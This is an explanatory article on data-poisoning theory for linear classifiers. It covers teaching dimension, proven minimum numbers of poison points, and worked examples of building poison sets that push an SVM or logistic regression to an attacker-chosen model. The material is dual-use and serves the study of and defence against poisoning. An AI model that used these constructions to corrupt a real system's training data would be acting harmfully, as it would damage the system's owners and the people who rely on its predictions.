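# How many poisoned training points an attack needs, and which models poisoning cannot produce

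## What does it mean to push a learner to a chosen model?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. The attacker plants examples in the training data but doesn't directly alter the program or the finished model. Ordinary training on those examples then harms the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Two years later, researchers sent a spam filter junk mail full of words from legitimate mail. After training on it, the filter wrongly flagged more legitimate mail. Such attacks are called indiscriminate poisoning, which means adding training points to raise a model's overall test error, the share of new examples it misclassifies. Other poisoning attacks are narrower and target a single test input or any input that carries a hidden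 trigger.

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker can first pick a bad model, then search for training points that make the learner return it. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) treats poisoning as a kind of teaching in which the learner is taught a bad model, and *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) calls such attacks model-targeted. The target model is a parameter vector, the list of numbers that the attacker wants training to return. Once this vector is fixed, it is possible to prove how many added points are needed to produce it and whether any number of them can.

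### How training picks a model

Most of the exact answers concern linear classifiers. A linear classifier has one weight for each feature of the input. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and assigns the class +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. If w is the vector of weights and x is the input, this total is the inner product w·x. The signed input is s = yx, where y is the true label (+1 or −1). The margin is m = w·s, and a positive margin means the classification is correct.

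Learners minimise a loss function, which is an easier-to-minimise substitute for the number of mistakes, because finding the weights with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard even for linear rules, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. Three loss functions recur throughout the theory of poisoning.

| Loss | Formula for one point | At margin −1 | At margin 1 | At margin 3 | Gradient |
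|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | ½(y − w·x)² | 2 | 0 | 2 | (m − 1)s |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −s if m < 1, zero if m > 1 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))) | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 | −s / (1 + exp(m)) |

The squared loss comes from regression, where the label can be any number. It is an odd fit for classification because a point far on the correct side, at margin 3, has the same loss as a point on the wrong side at margin −1. The hinge loss falls to zero at margin 1 and stays there. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

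Training on n points then means finding the weights that minimise

(1/n) × (sum of the losses over all n points) + C_R × ½‖w‖².

The second term, the regulariser, grows with the squared length of the weight vector, so it pulls the weights towards zero. The constant C_R sets the strength of that pull. With the hinge loss, this learner is a support vector machine (SVM); with the logistic loss, it is regularised logistic regression; and with the squared loss, it is ridge regression. Papers scale the two terms differently, which can cause errors when combining their formulas. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) adds up the losses without dividing by n and writes λ for the weight of the regulariser. This λ corresponds to n × C_R, so a fixed λ gets weaker relative to the data as the dataset grows, whereas a fixed C_R keeps the same relative strength.

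The last column of the table holds the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. It shows how the loss of that one point would change if the weights moved a little. At the bottom of a smooth valley all slopes are zero, and the same is true of the training objective at its minimum. Multiplied through by the number of points, this gives the stationarity condition for a learner that trains on N clean points and n_p poison points:

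(sum of clean gradients) + (sum of poison gradients) + (N + n_p) × C_R × w = 0.

The hinge loss has a kink at margin exactly 1, where any value between −s and zero can serve as the gradient. All three losses are convex, so any weights that satisfy the condition minimise the objective. If C_R is above zero, the minimum is also unique, so training returns those weights. Neural networks lack this guarantee because their objectives can have many points with zero slope. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore require only that the gradient vanish for an attack to succeed, a definition that covers both convex losses and neural networks.

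Choosing the target w fixes the sum of the clean gradients at w. The poison points must supply gradients that cancel this sum plus the gradient of the regulariser. An attacker can check whether a given poison set meets this condition by adding the gradients at w, without training a model.

### What the attacker knows and may do

The usual formal setting is a game, which *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) describes in three moves. First, a clean training set is drawn. Then the attacker, who knows the clean data and the whole training procedure, including the loss and the regulariser, adds poison points. Finally, the learner trains on all the data.

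The attacker may add points but may not change or delete any. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this restriction by noting that real systems constantly collect reviews, clicks and insurance claims, so anyone can contribute, while altering stored records would first require a break-in. The restriction also affects the arithmetic. Replacing a clean point removes its gradient from the sum and adds the gradient of a poisoned one, so a limit proved for an attacker who only adds points does not automatically hold for one who replaces them. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for instance, covers attackers who modify or replace up to a set number of existing samples.

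The size of the attack is either the poison count n_p, which is the number of poisoned points added, or the poison ratio ε = n_p/N, where N is the number of clean points. The ratio differs from the poisoned share of the final training set, which is ε/(1 + ε). For example, a ratio of 1 means that half the training set is poisoned. The two are nearly equal at the small ratios common in experiments, where a ratio of 3% gives a share of 2.9%.

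The poison points must also come from an admissible set, which contains the inputs and labels that the application accepts. For example, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes images whose normalised pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. A defence can shrink the set further, for instance by removing points far from the centre of the data. By contrast, the 2020 paper by Suya and colleagues allows any element of the input space with any label.

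Mei and Zhu call full attacker knowledge a strong assumption but defend it as a starting point, and the 2020 paper concedes that it may be unrealistic in many scenarios. Some work assumes less. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), the attacker knows the class of models but neither the loss nor the training procedure, and can only flip labels. Steinhardt and colleagues defend assuming full knowledge, arguing that relying on secrecy is poor security practice and that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details.

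A proof of impossibility has a better reason to assume an informed attacker. Such an attacker can ignore what they know, so they can do anything an ignorant attacker can. If the informed attacker needs at least 500 points, so does every less informed one. It also helps to assume a large admissible set, because a limit that holds when every input and label is allowed still holds when most of them are forbidden. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against altered inputs, makes a similar point about those defences. Robustness against an attacker with complete knowledge implies robustness against one without it, but the reverse is not true. Successful attacks don't carry over in the same way, because an attack that works with full knowledge of the clean data may well fail for an outsider who has to guess what the data is.

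### A thousand points on a line

Most of the arguments can be followed with a small example of 1,000 clean points, each with a single feature and signed input +1. Half of them could be at x = 1 with label +1 and half at x = −1 with label −1; all three losses are the same for both kinds. The model is one number w with no offset, and its margin on every clean point is w. It therefore classifies all 1,000 points correctly if w is positive and misclassifies all of them if w is negative. New test points come from the same two locations.

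Training on the clean data with a very weak regulariser gives a weight of about 1 for both the squared and hinge losses. The logistic loss keeps falling as w grows, so it has no minimum without a regulariser. With C_R = 0.01, the weight settles at about 3.4. Test error is zero for all three losses.

The attacker wants a negative weight, say w = −1. At that target each clean point has margin −1, and the gradients in the table add up to −1,000 under the hinge loss, about −731 under the logistic loss and −2,000 under the squared loss. Leaving the regulariser aside, the poison points' gradients must add up to the opposite amount. The number of poison points needed depends on how much gradient a single admissible point can contribute at the target, which differs sharply between losses.

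### Four goals with four different prices

"Push the learner to a bad model" can mean several things. In the strictest sense, the learner must end up with the exact parameter vector the attacker chose, such as w = −1.

A looser goal is to produce any model close to the target, which requires a measure of closeness. Suya and colleagues (2020) use loss, counting one model as close to another if, at every admissible point, its loss exceeds the other's by no more than a set tolerance. Suppose the example allows only inputs between −1 and 1. Then the hinge losses of w = −1 and w = −0.9 never differ by more than 0.1. Without that restriction, the difference can be arbitrarily large. Closeness therefore depends on which points are admissible as well as on the two weight vectors. One model can also be close to another without the reverse being true.

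An attacker may care only about the decision boundary, the line or plane that separates the two classes. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no classification, so w = −0.01 classifies every point the same way as w = −1, and it may take fewer poisoned points to reach. In the example, moving the target from −1 to −0.01 cuts the size of the total clean gradient from 2,000 to 1,010 under the squared loss, and from 731 to about 502 under the logistic loss. For this reason, Liu and Zhu separately count the examples needed to teach the exact vector and the boundary. For an SVM that sees no clean data, they find that the number of examples needed for the exact vector grows with the vector's squared length, while the number needed for the boundary does not.

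Finally, the attacker may want to raise test error by a given amount and not care which model does it. On the line, this is the same as the boundary goal, since every negative weight gives 100% error. With two or more features, more models meet this goal than the boundary goal, because many different boundaries misclassify the same share of points. Lu and colleagues put all the models that are bad enough into one set and count the attack as a success if poisoning can produce any of them. They add that checking every model may be computationally infeasible when the set is large.

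Test error is also only loosely connected to the loss that training minimises. In the example, moving the weight from 0.01 to −0.01 raises the average hinge loss on the clean points only from 0.99 to 1.01, but it raises the test error from 0 to 100%. Moving the weight further, to −10, raises the loss to 11 and leaves the test error at 100%. A theorem about loss therefore needs a further argument before it implies anything about test error.

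An attack that produces exactly w = −1 meets all four goals. But a minimum number of poisoned points proved for w = −1 may not apply to the other goals. Even if w = −1 takes at least 500 points, w = −0.01 might take only 50 and cause just as much test error. To show that an attacker needs many points to raise the test error, a proof has to cover every model that would raise it.

### "At least this many" and "this many will do"

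Papers on poisoning report two kinds of bounds on the number of poisoned points. A lower bound means that every attack needs at least that many points, while an upper bound means that some attack succeeds with that many. One working poison set is enough to establish an upper bound, and anyone can check it by training on the set. Establishing a lower bound requires an argument that covers all admissible poison sets, including those nobody has thought of, which experiments cannot supply. Steinhardt and colleagues observe that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one.

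Liu and Zhu prove a lower bound on the size of any training set that yields the target model, then construct a set that yields it. When the two sizes match, that size is the minimum. For the squared, hinge and logistic losses, the sizes are equal or, because of rounding, differ by at most one. The gap can be much wider when the training set also contains clean data, as Suya and colleagues found on two image datasets in a 2020 paper. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a proven lower bound of 150 points for a target, and an attack reaches the target with 400. The true minimum is between 150 and 400, and the gap could come from an inefficient attack, a weak lower bound or both. If the same attack fails with 200 points, the range doesn't change.

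An upper bound on the damage any attack can do also gives a lower bound on the number of poison points needed for a given amount of damage. Steinhardt and colleagues compute the highest test loss that any attack can cause at a given poison ratio. Their bound is approximate, and assumes that the training data resemble the test data and that the defence's outlier filter discards little useful data. For example, if no attack with up to 30 poison points per 1,000 clean ones can raise the test error above 10%, an attacker who wants 11% needs at least 31 per 1,000.

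## How many examples produce a given model when there are no clean data?

If the training set contains no clean data, the attacker writes all of it, and only the regulariser limits the attack. Real attackers rarely have this much control. But in this case we can calculate exactly how many examples the attacker needs, and much of the argument also applies when the learner sees clean data.

A harmless version of this problem arises in education. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) posed the task of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model, and one possible use is designing better lessons for people.

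### Teaching dimension

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) measures how hard a class of candidate rules is to teach by its teaching dimension, the smallest number of labelled examples needed to single out the hardest target in the class. The examples have to work for every learner that returns a rule consistent with them. Otherwise, a teacher and a learner could agree on a code in which the choice of inputs identifies the target and the labels don't matter.

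Liu and Zhu illustrate the idea with the integers from 1 to 10 and rules that label integers below some threshold −1 and the rest +1. A teacher can teach the threshold 9 with two examples, 8 labelled −1 and 9 labelled +1, because no other rule fits both. The threshold 11 labels every integer −1, so one example, 10 labelled −1, is enough.

This fails when the threshold can be any real number. Any finite set of examples leaves a gap between the largest negative input and the smallest positive one, and every threshold in the gap fits, so the teaching dimension is infinite for every target. Yet an SVM returns a chosen threshold from just two examples, one on each side at equal distances from it. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes the infinity partly to the assumption that the learner treats all consistent rules equally. An SVM instead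 returns the rule that minimises its training objective.

Liu and Zhu therefore define the teaching dimension for one target and one learner as the size of the smallest training set from which that learner returns only the target. This size can depend heavily on the learner. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs and 101 rules. One rule labels every input negative, and each of the others labels a different single input positive and the rest negative. A learner that keeps every rule consistent with its training data must see all 100 inputs before it returns only the all-negative rule. A learner built to assume that a helpful teacher would show it the positive input, if there were one, returns the all-negative rule after a single negative example.

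### What one example can contribute

Liu and Zhu's main lower bound comes from the stationarity condition. Take a linear learner without an offset that minimises the sum of the losses plus (λ/2)‖w‖². If training returns the target w, then

(sum of the gradients at w) + λw = 0.

For the hinge and logistic losses, each example's gradient is −c × s, where s is the signed input and c is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the margin. Moving the gradients to the other side gives

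λw = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ.

This is one equation for every weight. Taking the inner product of both sides with w reduces them to a single equation, because w·s is the margin m:

λ‖w‖² = c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + cₙmₙ.

The left side depends only on the target and the regulariser. If each example can contribute at most K to the right side, then n × K must be at least λ‖w‖², so the attacker needs at least λ‖w‖²/K examples, rounded up.

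This cap exists because c shrinks as the margin grows. Moving an example further in the direction of w makes s longer, but it also raises the margin, and the loss is flatter at larger margins. Moving the example perpendicular to w leaves the margin unchanged and only adds a pull in that perpendicular direction, which other examples then have to cancel.

For the hinge loss, c is 1 when the margin is below 1, 0 when it is above 1, and any value from 0 to 1 when it is exactly 1. An example therefore contributes at most 1, which happens at a margin of 1, so an SVM needs at least λ‖w‖² examples.

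For the logistic loss, c = 1/(1 + eᵐ), so an example with margin t contributes t/(1 + eᵗ). This is small when t is near zero, and small again when t is large. At the peak the derivative is zero, which happens when

1 + eᵗ = t × eᵗ, or equivalently (t − 1) × eᵗ = 1.

Dividing by e gives (t − 1) × eᵗ⁻¹ = 1/e. Lambert's W function is the solution of W(x) × e^W(x) = x, so t − 1 = W(1/e) ≈ 0.2785 and the peak is at t ≈ 1.2785. The height of the peak is also about 0.2785, because replacing 1 + eᵗ by t × eᵗ in the contribution leaves 1/eᵗ, which equals t − 1 by the second form of the condition. Logistic regression therefore needs at least λ‖w‖²/0.2785 examples, about 3.6 times as many as an SVM. The same constant appears in Lu and colleagues' threshold for poisoning logistic regression when clean data are present.

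In ridge regression, an example contributes (w·x)(y − w·x). An attacker who can use any number as the label can make this as large as they like by raising y, and so needs few examples. If labels must be +1 or −1, the contribution is m(1 − m), which never exceeds 1/4, so by the same argument the attacker needs at least 4λ‖w‖² examples.

### Training sets that meet the bound

Most of the training sets that Liu and Zhu use to match these bounds consist of copies of one example, so they look nothing like ordinary data.

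With λ = 1 and a target with ‖w‖² = 10, ten copies of the input w/10 with label +1 are enough for the SVM. Each has margin 1, and together their gradients can supply −w, which cancels the regulariser's +w. Logistic regression needs 36 copies of an input at about 0.12w, because 10/0.2785 is 35.9. Ridge regression needs only one example, such as the input w with label 11. The target predicts 10 at that input, and the extra 1 in the label offsets the regulariser's gradient. If labels had to be ±1, the squared loss would need 40 examples.

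The table gives Liu and Zhu's results for learners with and without an offset, the constant that shifts the boundary away from the origin. The figures in brackets are for λ‖w‖² = 10, and w excludes the offset.

| Learner | Exact weights, no offset | Exact weights and offset | Boundary only, no offset | Boundary only, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | – | – |
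| SVM | λ‖w‖², rounded up (10) | 2 × (λ‖w‖²/2, rounded up) (10) | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | λ‖w‖²/0.2785, rounded up (36) | 2 × (λ‖w‖²/0.557, rounded up) (36) | 1 | 2 |

The learners with an offset don't regularise it, so the positive and negative examples must pull on it equally. Liu and Zhu's sets for the SVM and logistic regression are half positive and half negative, so their size is even. When λ‖w‖² is 9, for example, their lower bound for the SVM is 9 but their set has 10 examples. They didn't determine the exact minimum, and suspected that the gap between the bound and the set's size was a technicality.

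None of the counts in the table depends on the number of features. A target with a million weights needs no more examples than a target with ten if the two weight vectors have the same norm. High dimension therefore does not protect a regularised linear learner against an attacker who can choose any input.

These counts also assume that the training objective sums the losses. If it averages them instead, λ becomes n × C_R and the number of examples cancels from both sides of the condition. For an SVM, the condition is then C_R × ‖w‖² ≤ 1. With C_R = 0.01, one example produces any target whose squared length is at most 100, and no training set of any size produces a longer one. For logistic regression with the same C_R, the largest squared length is 27.85.

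### Directions that the regulariser ignores

Liu and Zhu prove another lower bound by counting degrees of freedom. If the regulariser doesn't constrain the weights in some direction, the data must determine them in that direction, or training has many equally good solutions. This takes at least one example per unconstrained direction, plus one more if the regulariser penalises the target model at all. The bound is 1 for a learner that regularises every weight, and 2 if the learner also has an unregularised offset. These are the ridge regression figures in the table.

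With no regulariser, the bound equals the number of features, d. Kumar and colleagues studied this case for the perceptron, a linear classifier whose loss is zero on every correctly classified point. Producing even the boundary alone requires a number of examples that grows in proportion to d. Their set has d + 1 examples. The first d lie on the boundary and sum to zero, so the learned weights cannot tilt towards any of them without misclassifying another. The last determines which side is positive.

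They also covered kernel methods, which fit a linear classifier to transformed features and so can draw curved boundaries. With a polynomial kernel, the number of examples needed grows with the number of transformed features, provided the target meets a mild condition. A kernel of degree 3 turns 10 original features into 220. With a Gaussian kernel, no finite set of examples produces the exact model, but a finite set can produce an approximation. In *The Teaching Dimension of Regularized Kernel Learners*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that regularisation reduces the number needed for linear and polynomial learners. With a Gaussian kernel, the exact model still takes infinitely many examples, but an approximation can take exponentially fewer than without a regulariser.

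A regulariser can thus make the attack harder, because it penalises long weight vectors, or easier, because it determines the weights in any direction that the examples leave unconstrained.

### One example is enough for the boundary

In the worked case, the attacker needs 10 examples for the SVM and 36 for logistic regression because the target is the full-length w. A shorter copy of w has the same boundary and does the same damage. If the copy is short enough, a single example can produce it. For the SVM, shrinking w to 0.31 of its length is enough, because that brings λ‖w‖² below 1. For logistic regression, w has to shrink to about 0.16 of its length.

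The same theory gives separate counts for producing a model's boundary and its exact weights, and the two are easy to confuse. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025), which compares choosing lawsuits with teaching, cites the result as two examples for any linear separator. Two is the correct count for the boundary of an SVM with an offset, but the exact weights can take any number of examples, depending on the length of the weight vector.

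The same caution applies to bounds on the number of poisoned points needed to produce a particular target vector, because a large minimum may be due almost entirely to the vector's length.

### From teaching to poisoning

Mei and Zhu had already applied the teaching view to attacks on existing data. Their attacker alters a clean dataset to try to minimise the sum of the attacker's risk, such as the distance between the learned model and the target, and the effort, which measures how much the data have changed. This is a two-level problem, since the attacker must train on each candidate dataset to find out which model it produces. Such problems are NP-hard in general. For convex learners that meet some regularity conditions, Mei and Zhu replaced the inner training problem with its stationarity conditions and then used gradient steps to improve the data.

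They tested the method on 1,600 wines, using an SVM that predicts quality from 11 measurements. The target model made alcohol appear to be the only measurement that affects quality. Their attack produced this model with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack that changed each wine's data separately. Effort is based on the squared changes to the features. In a second test, on 4,601 emails, the target was a spam filter that does not use the word "credit". The attack took an effort of 232, compared with 390 for erasing the word from every email.

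The attack that takes the least effort depends heavily on how effort is measured. Mei and Zhu's third dataset records how many days a lake in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000, with a downward trend of 0.1 days per year. To hide the trend by making linear regression fit a flat line, an attacker who minimizes the total squared change alters all 101 records, while one who minimizes the total absolute change alters only the last record, by a large amount. Neither result gives a minimum number of added points, because the attacker in these experiments only changes existing records.

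## How many poison points does any attack need when clean data are present?

When the training set contains N clean points, the poison has to outweigh both them and the regulariser. Suya and colleagues proved a lower bound on how many poison points this takes for any attack that only adds points. They note that an earlier bound by Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) applies only to learners that train with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record.

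### The bound

The theorem sets the target against a comparison model, which can be any other weights that the learner could return. Write w for the target and v for the comparison model. The bound uses these quantities:

- L(w) and L(v) are the total losses of the two models on the N clean points.
- R(w) and R(v) are their regulariser values, ½‖w‖² and ½‖v‖², and C_R is the regulariser's strength.
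- M(v) is the largest amount by which v's loss can exceed w's on a single admissible point.

Theorem 2 of the paper then says that any poison set that makes training return w has at least this many points:

n_p ≥ [L(w) − L(v) + N × C_R × (R(w) − R(v))] / [M(v) + C_R × (R(v) − R(w))].

The numerator is how much worse the target does than v on the clean data, regulariser included. The denominator is the most that one poison point can reduce this deficit. The theorem takes the supremum of this ratio over all v, which is the largest ratio or, if there is no largest, the value that the ratios approach from below.

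### Why fewer points cannot work

The proof adds up each point's contribution to the training objective. Training minimises the average loss plus C_R × R. Multiplying this by the number of points, N + n_p, gives a total to which each point contributes its own loss plus C_R × R, and training selects the model with the lowest total.

On the clean points alone, the target's total is higher than v's by the numerator, A. Each poison point adds to both totals, but it adds at most B, the denominator, more to v's total than to the target's. After n_p poison points, the target's total is therefore still higher than v's by at least A − n_p × B. If n_p is smaller than A/B, this bound is positive, so v has the lower total and training cannot return the target.

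B is a maximum over all admissible points, so the argument applies to every poison set of that size. If A is positive and B is zero or negative, no number of poison points can make up the deficit.

The proof does not require a convex loss, so Suya and colleagues present the theorem as applying to any loss function. But it does require training to find the model with the lowest total loss. An algorithm that can stop at another point of zero slope, such as neural network training, might return a target with a higher total loss than v.

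### Choosing a comparison model

This example again uses the thousand clean points on a line, with the hinge loss, no regulariser and a target weight of −1. Poison inputs may lie anywhere between −5 and 5, with either label, so signed inputs also range from −5 to 5. The target has a loss of 2 on each clean point, for a total of 2,000.

The obvious comparison model is +1, which has no loss on the clean data, so the target's deficit is the full 2,000. The point that most raises the loss of +1 relative to the target's has signed input −5, for instance x = 5 with label −1. Its loss is 6 under +1 and 0 under the target, so the attacker needs at least 2,000/6 points, which rounds up to 334.

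Choosing the weight 0 gives a bound of 1,000 points, three times the previous bound, even though this weight doesn't classify anything. Its hinge loss is 1 on every point, clean or poisoned, which cuts the deficit to 1,000. But each poison point can reduce that deficit by at most 1, because the target's loss is never below zero.

| Comparison weight | Target's deficit on clean data | Most one poison point can recover | Poison points needed, at least |
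|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 11 | 182 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 6 | 334 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 3.5 | 429 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| −0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 1,000 |

All five bounds are valid, and a poor choice of v only gives a weaker bound. A weight below −1 gives no information because it does even worse than the target on the clean data, which makes the numerator negative.

The stationarity condition confirms that 1,000 is the minimum. At w = −1 the clean gradients add up to −1,000, so the poison gradients must add up to +1,000. A poison point with signed input s has margin −s at the target. Its gradient is 0.5 at s = −0.5 and zero at s = −5, where the margin is 5 and the loss is flat. The largest gradient a point can have is 1, at s = −1, so at least 1,000 points are needed. A thousand copies of s = −1 satisfy the condition, but without a regulariser every weight between −1 and 1 then ties for the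 lowest total loss. One more copy breaks the tie in favour of −1.

Comparing the target with +1 gives a weak bound because the points it counts can't make training return the target. Adding 334 copies of s = −5 raises the total loss for +1 to 2,004, above the target's 2,000. But the weight −0.2, like the target, has zero loss on those copies, and its clean loss is only 1,200, so training returns −0.2. A good comparison model still has a competitive total loss after the attacker adds the points that most raise the clean model's loss.

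The bound counts each copy of a repeated poison point separately. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) instead limits the number of distinct points. It shows that for SVMs and logistic regression with two classes, an attacker never needs more than two distinct poison points, provided that the admissible inputs for each class form a convex set. In the example, one distinct point is enough, but the attacker still has to insert it a thousand times.

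### Finding comparison models by running an attack

With hundreds of features, there are too many comparison models to tabulate, so Suya and colleagues use the ones their own attack trains as it builds the poison set one point at a time. At each step, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, then adds the admissible point on which that model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most. That excess is M(v) for the current model, so each step also gives a lower bound with almost no extra computation. The procedure returns the highest of these bounds.

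On the line, the attack starts from the clean model, +1, which gives the bound of 334. It adds copies of s = −5 until the trained weight falls to −0.2, which takes about 200 copies. Using −0.2 as the comparison model gives a bound of 1,000, the best possible. The copies of s = −5 have no gradient at the target, so the attack still has to add about 1,000 copies of s = −1, for a total of about 1,200 points. The lower bound is exact here, so the excess of about 200 points comes entirely from the attack.

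The choice of v matters more with a regulariser. With C_R = 0.01, a comparison weight of 0 gives 1,005/0.995, which rounds up to 1,011 points. A weight of −0.5 gives 1,016 and −0.99 gives 1,021. As v approaches the target w, the unrounded ratio rises towards 1,010/0.99, about 1,020.2, but never reaches it, which is why the theorem needs a supremum. The stationarity condition gives the same limit because, when v is very close to w, the difference between their losses is almost exactly a gradient multiplied by a small step.

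### What happens when inputs have no limits

M(v) depends on the admissible set. If inputs can be arbitrarily large, a point far enough away can make +1's loss exceed the target's by any amount, so the bound from +1 drops to zero. Suya and colleagues say that their lower bounds are 0 when the loss difference is unbounded, and that the attacker then needs only a few points, possibly just one. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* likewise says that an attacker who can place points anywhere generally needs very few.

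This remark is too pessimistic for the exact target −1. The theorem allows any comparison model v, including the zero model, which has loss 1 on every input. M(0) therefore cannot exceed 1, and the bound is still 1,000. The gradient argument is consistent with this, because a point beyond s = −1 contributes nothing to the gradient at the target. The remark does hold for comparison models whose loss can exceed the target's without limit.

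When inputs can be large, an attack needs few poison points to reach a target model with small weights. A single poison point with signed input −2,000 has a gradient of 2,000 until the weight falls to −0.0005. This outweighs the clean data's gradient of −1,000, so training returns a weight of −0.0005, and the model misclassifies every test point. The claim that a few points suffice is therefore correct for causing this damage, but not for producing every model that would cause it.

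Limits on the inputs therefore matter most for these short targets. For w = −0.01 and inputs between −5 and 5, comparison weight 0 gives a deficit of 10, and each poisoned point recovers at most 0.05, so the attacker needs at least 200 points. A filter that keeps only inputs between −1 and 1 raises the minimum to 1,000. For w = −1, the minimum is 1,000 with or without the filter.

### Models that are merely close to the target

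Attackers rarely need the exact target model, and Corollary 1 of the paper extends the bound to any model close to it. A model w′ is close to the target, within a tolerance δ, if its loss on every admissible point is at most δ above the target's.

That definition limits how much worse w′ can be than the target, but a lower bound needs a limit on how much better w′ can be, because a model that fits the clean data much better than the target may be much easier to produce. The corollary therefore assumes two-way closeness, meaning that for some constant k, whenever one model is within δ of another, the other is within kδ of it. For the hinge loss, Suya and colleagues show that k can be r × q, where r is an upper bound on the sum of the absolute weights and q is an upper bound on the sum of the absolute features. On the line, with weights no larger than 1 and inputs no larger than 5, k is 5.

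The proof applies Theorem 2 to w′ and then replaces everything unknown about w′ with its worst case. On each clean point, w′ may have a loss up to kδ lower than the target's, so the deficit shrinks by up to N × kδ. On a poison point, it may gain another kδ over v. The regulariser of w′ is also unknown, so the corollary allows it to be anything from zero to a maximum R*. The result is

n_p ≥ [L(w) − L(v) − N × C_R × R* − N × kδ] / [M(v) + C_R × R* + kδ],

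again with the supremum over v. The last line of the paper's appendix proof has a minus sign before kδ in the denominator, but the inequality just above it requires the plus sign, which is also what the main text has.

The trouble is the factor N. A small allowance on each clean point adds up to a large one over the whole dataset, as the hinge example shows even without a regulariser:

| Tolerance δ | Best bound from Corollary 1 | True minimum |
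|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 905 | 990 |
| 0.1 | 334 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 143 | 800 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 600 |

The true minimum falls slowly as δ grows because the model within δ of −1 that needs the fewest poisoned points is −(1 − δ), which needs 1,000 × (1 − δ). The corollary instead allows the attacker to gain kδ on every clean point at once, which no single model near the target does. The comparison model that gives the best bound also changes as δ grows. It is still 0 at δ = 0.1, but at δ = 0.2 the deficit against 0 has disappeared and the best comparison is +1.

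R* can weaken the bound even more. For SVMs, the paper gives 1/C_R as a general value for R*, because a trained SVM never has a higher objective than the zero model. N × C_R × R* then equals N, which cancels the whole deficit of 1,000 against weight 0. The paper suggests tightening this term by bounding how far the regulariser of w′ can differ from the target's.

The corollary can easily become useless on realistic data. One of the paper's SVM targets, for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, has a total loss of 2,254.6 on 13,007 clean images. In the experiments, a model within 0.1 of the target counts as close enough. With k = 2, the allowance is already 13,007 × 2 × 0.1, or about 2,601, which is more than the target's entire loss.

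In their experiments, Suya and colleagues avoid the problem by using the model that the attack produced as the target in Theorem 2. This gives a bound without a tolerance, but only for that model. Another model just as close to the original target might take fewer poison points to produce.

### Computing the bound

The numerator is easy to compute for any pair of models because it depends only on their losses on the clean data. M(v) is harder to compute because it requires searching over every admissible input and label.

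For the hinge loss, the search is manageable. The difference between the two losses depends only on the point's margins under v and w. For each label, the places where either margin equals 1 divide the inputs into at most four regions, and the difference is linear within each. If every feature can take any value in a fixed range, a linear program finds the exact maximum in each region. Features that can only be 0 or 1 make the search harder, but the solver can let them vary between 0 and 1. This can only increase M(v), so the bound may be lower but is still valid.

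With the logistic loss, the difference is one smooth convex curve minus another, which is generally not concave. A search that climbs uphill can therefore stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. Suya and colleagues used a gradient method with random restarts, which was good enough to choose poison points for their attack. But they reported no lower bounds for logistic regression, because underestimating M(v) makes the ratio too large, and the bound could then exceed the number of points an attack needs. Lu and colleagues later cited this difficulty as a drawback of the theorem.

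Overestimating M(v) still gives a valid lower bound, because a larger denominator only makes the ratio smaller. An upper bound on M(v) is easy to find for the logistic loss, which is 1-Lipschitz in the margin, meaning the loss changes by at most as much as the margin does. M(v) therefore can't exceed the largest possible difference between the margins of v and w. If every feature lies between −5 and 5, this is 5 times the sum of the absolute differences between the weights of v and w, which can be computed without a search.

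With one-dimensional inputs, one can also compute M(v) exactly and see how far off the shortcut is. The target is again −1, with no regulariser and inputs between −5 and 5.

| Comparison weight | Target's deficit | Exact M(v) | Bound | M(v) by the Lipschitz shortcut | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| 0 | 620.1 | 0.686 | 904 | 5 | 125 |
| −0.9 | 72.1 | 0.0293 | 2,460 | 0.5 | 145 |

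The attack needs at least 2,626 poisoned points, because the clean gradients add up to about −731 and each poisoned point can offset at most 0.2785 of that. The Lipschitz shortcut gives a valid lower bound, but it is less than half the minimum. The gap is especially large near the target, where the shortcut doesn't account for how flat the logistic loss is at large margins.

Some comparison models allow better shortcuts. The zero model has a logistic loss of log 2 on every point, so M(0) is at most 0.693 for any number of features, which gives a bound of 895 here. Another good choice is a slightly shortened copy of the target, (1 − t) × w. Since the logistic loss is convex, M(v) for this copy is at most 0.2785 × t/(1 − t), again for any inputs. With t = 0.1 the bound is 2,331, and as t shrinks towards zero it rises to the true minimum of 2,626, which is also the threshold that Lu and colleagues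 derive from gradients. When the dataset has many features and tight limits on the inputs, a comparison model pointing in some other direction may give a higher bound, but finding its M(v) requires the search again.

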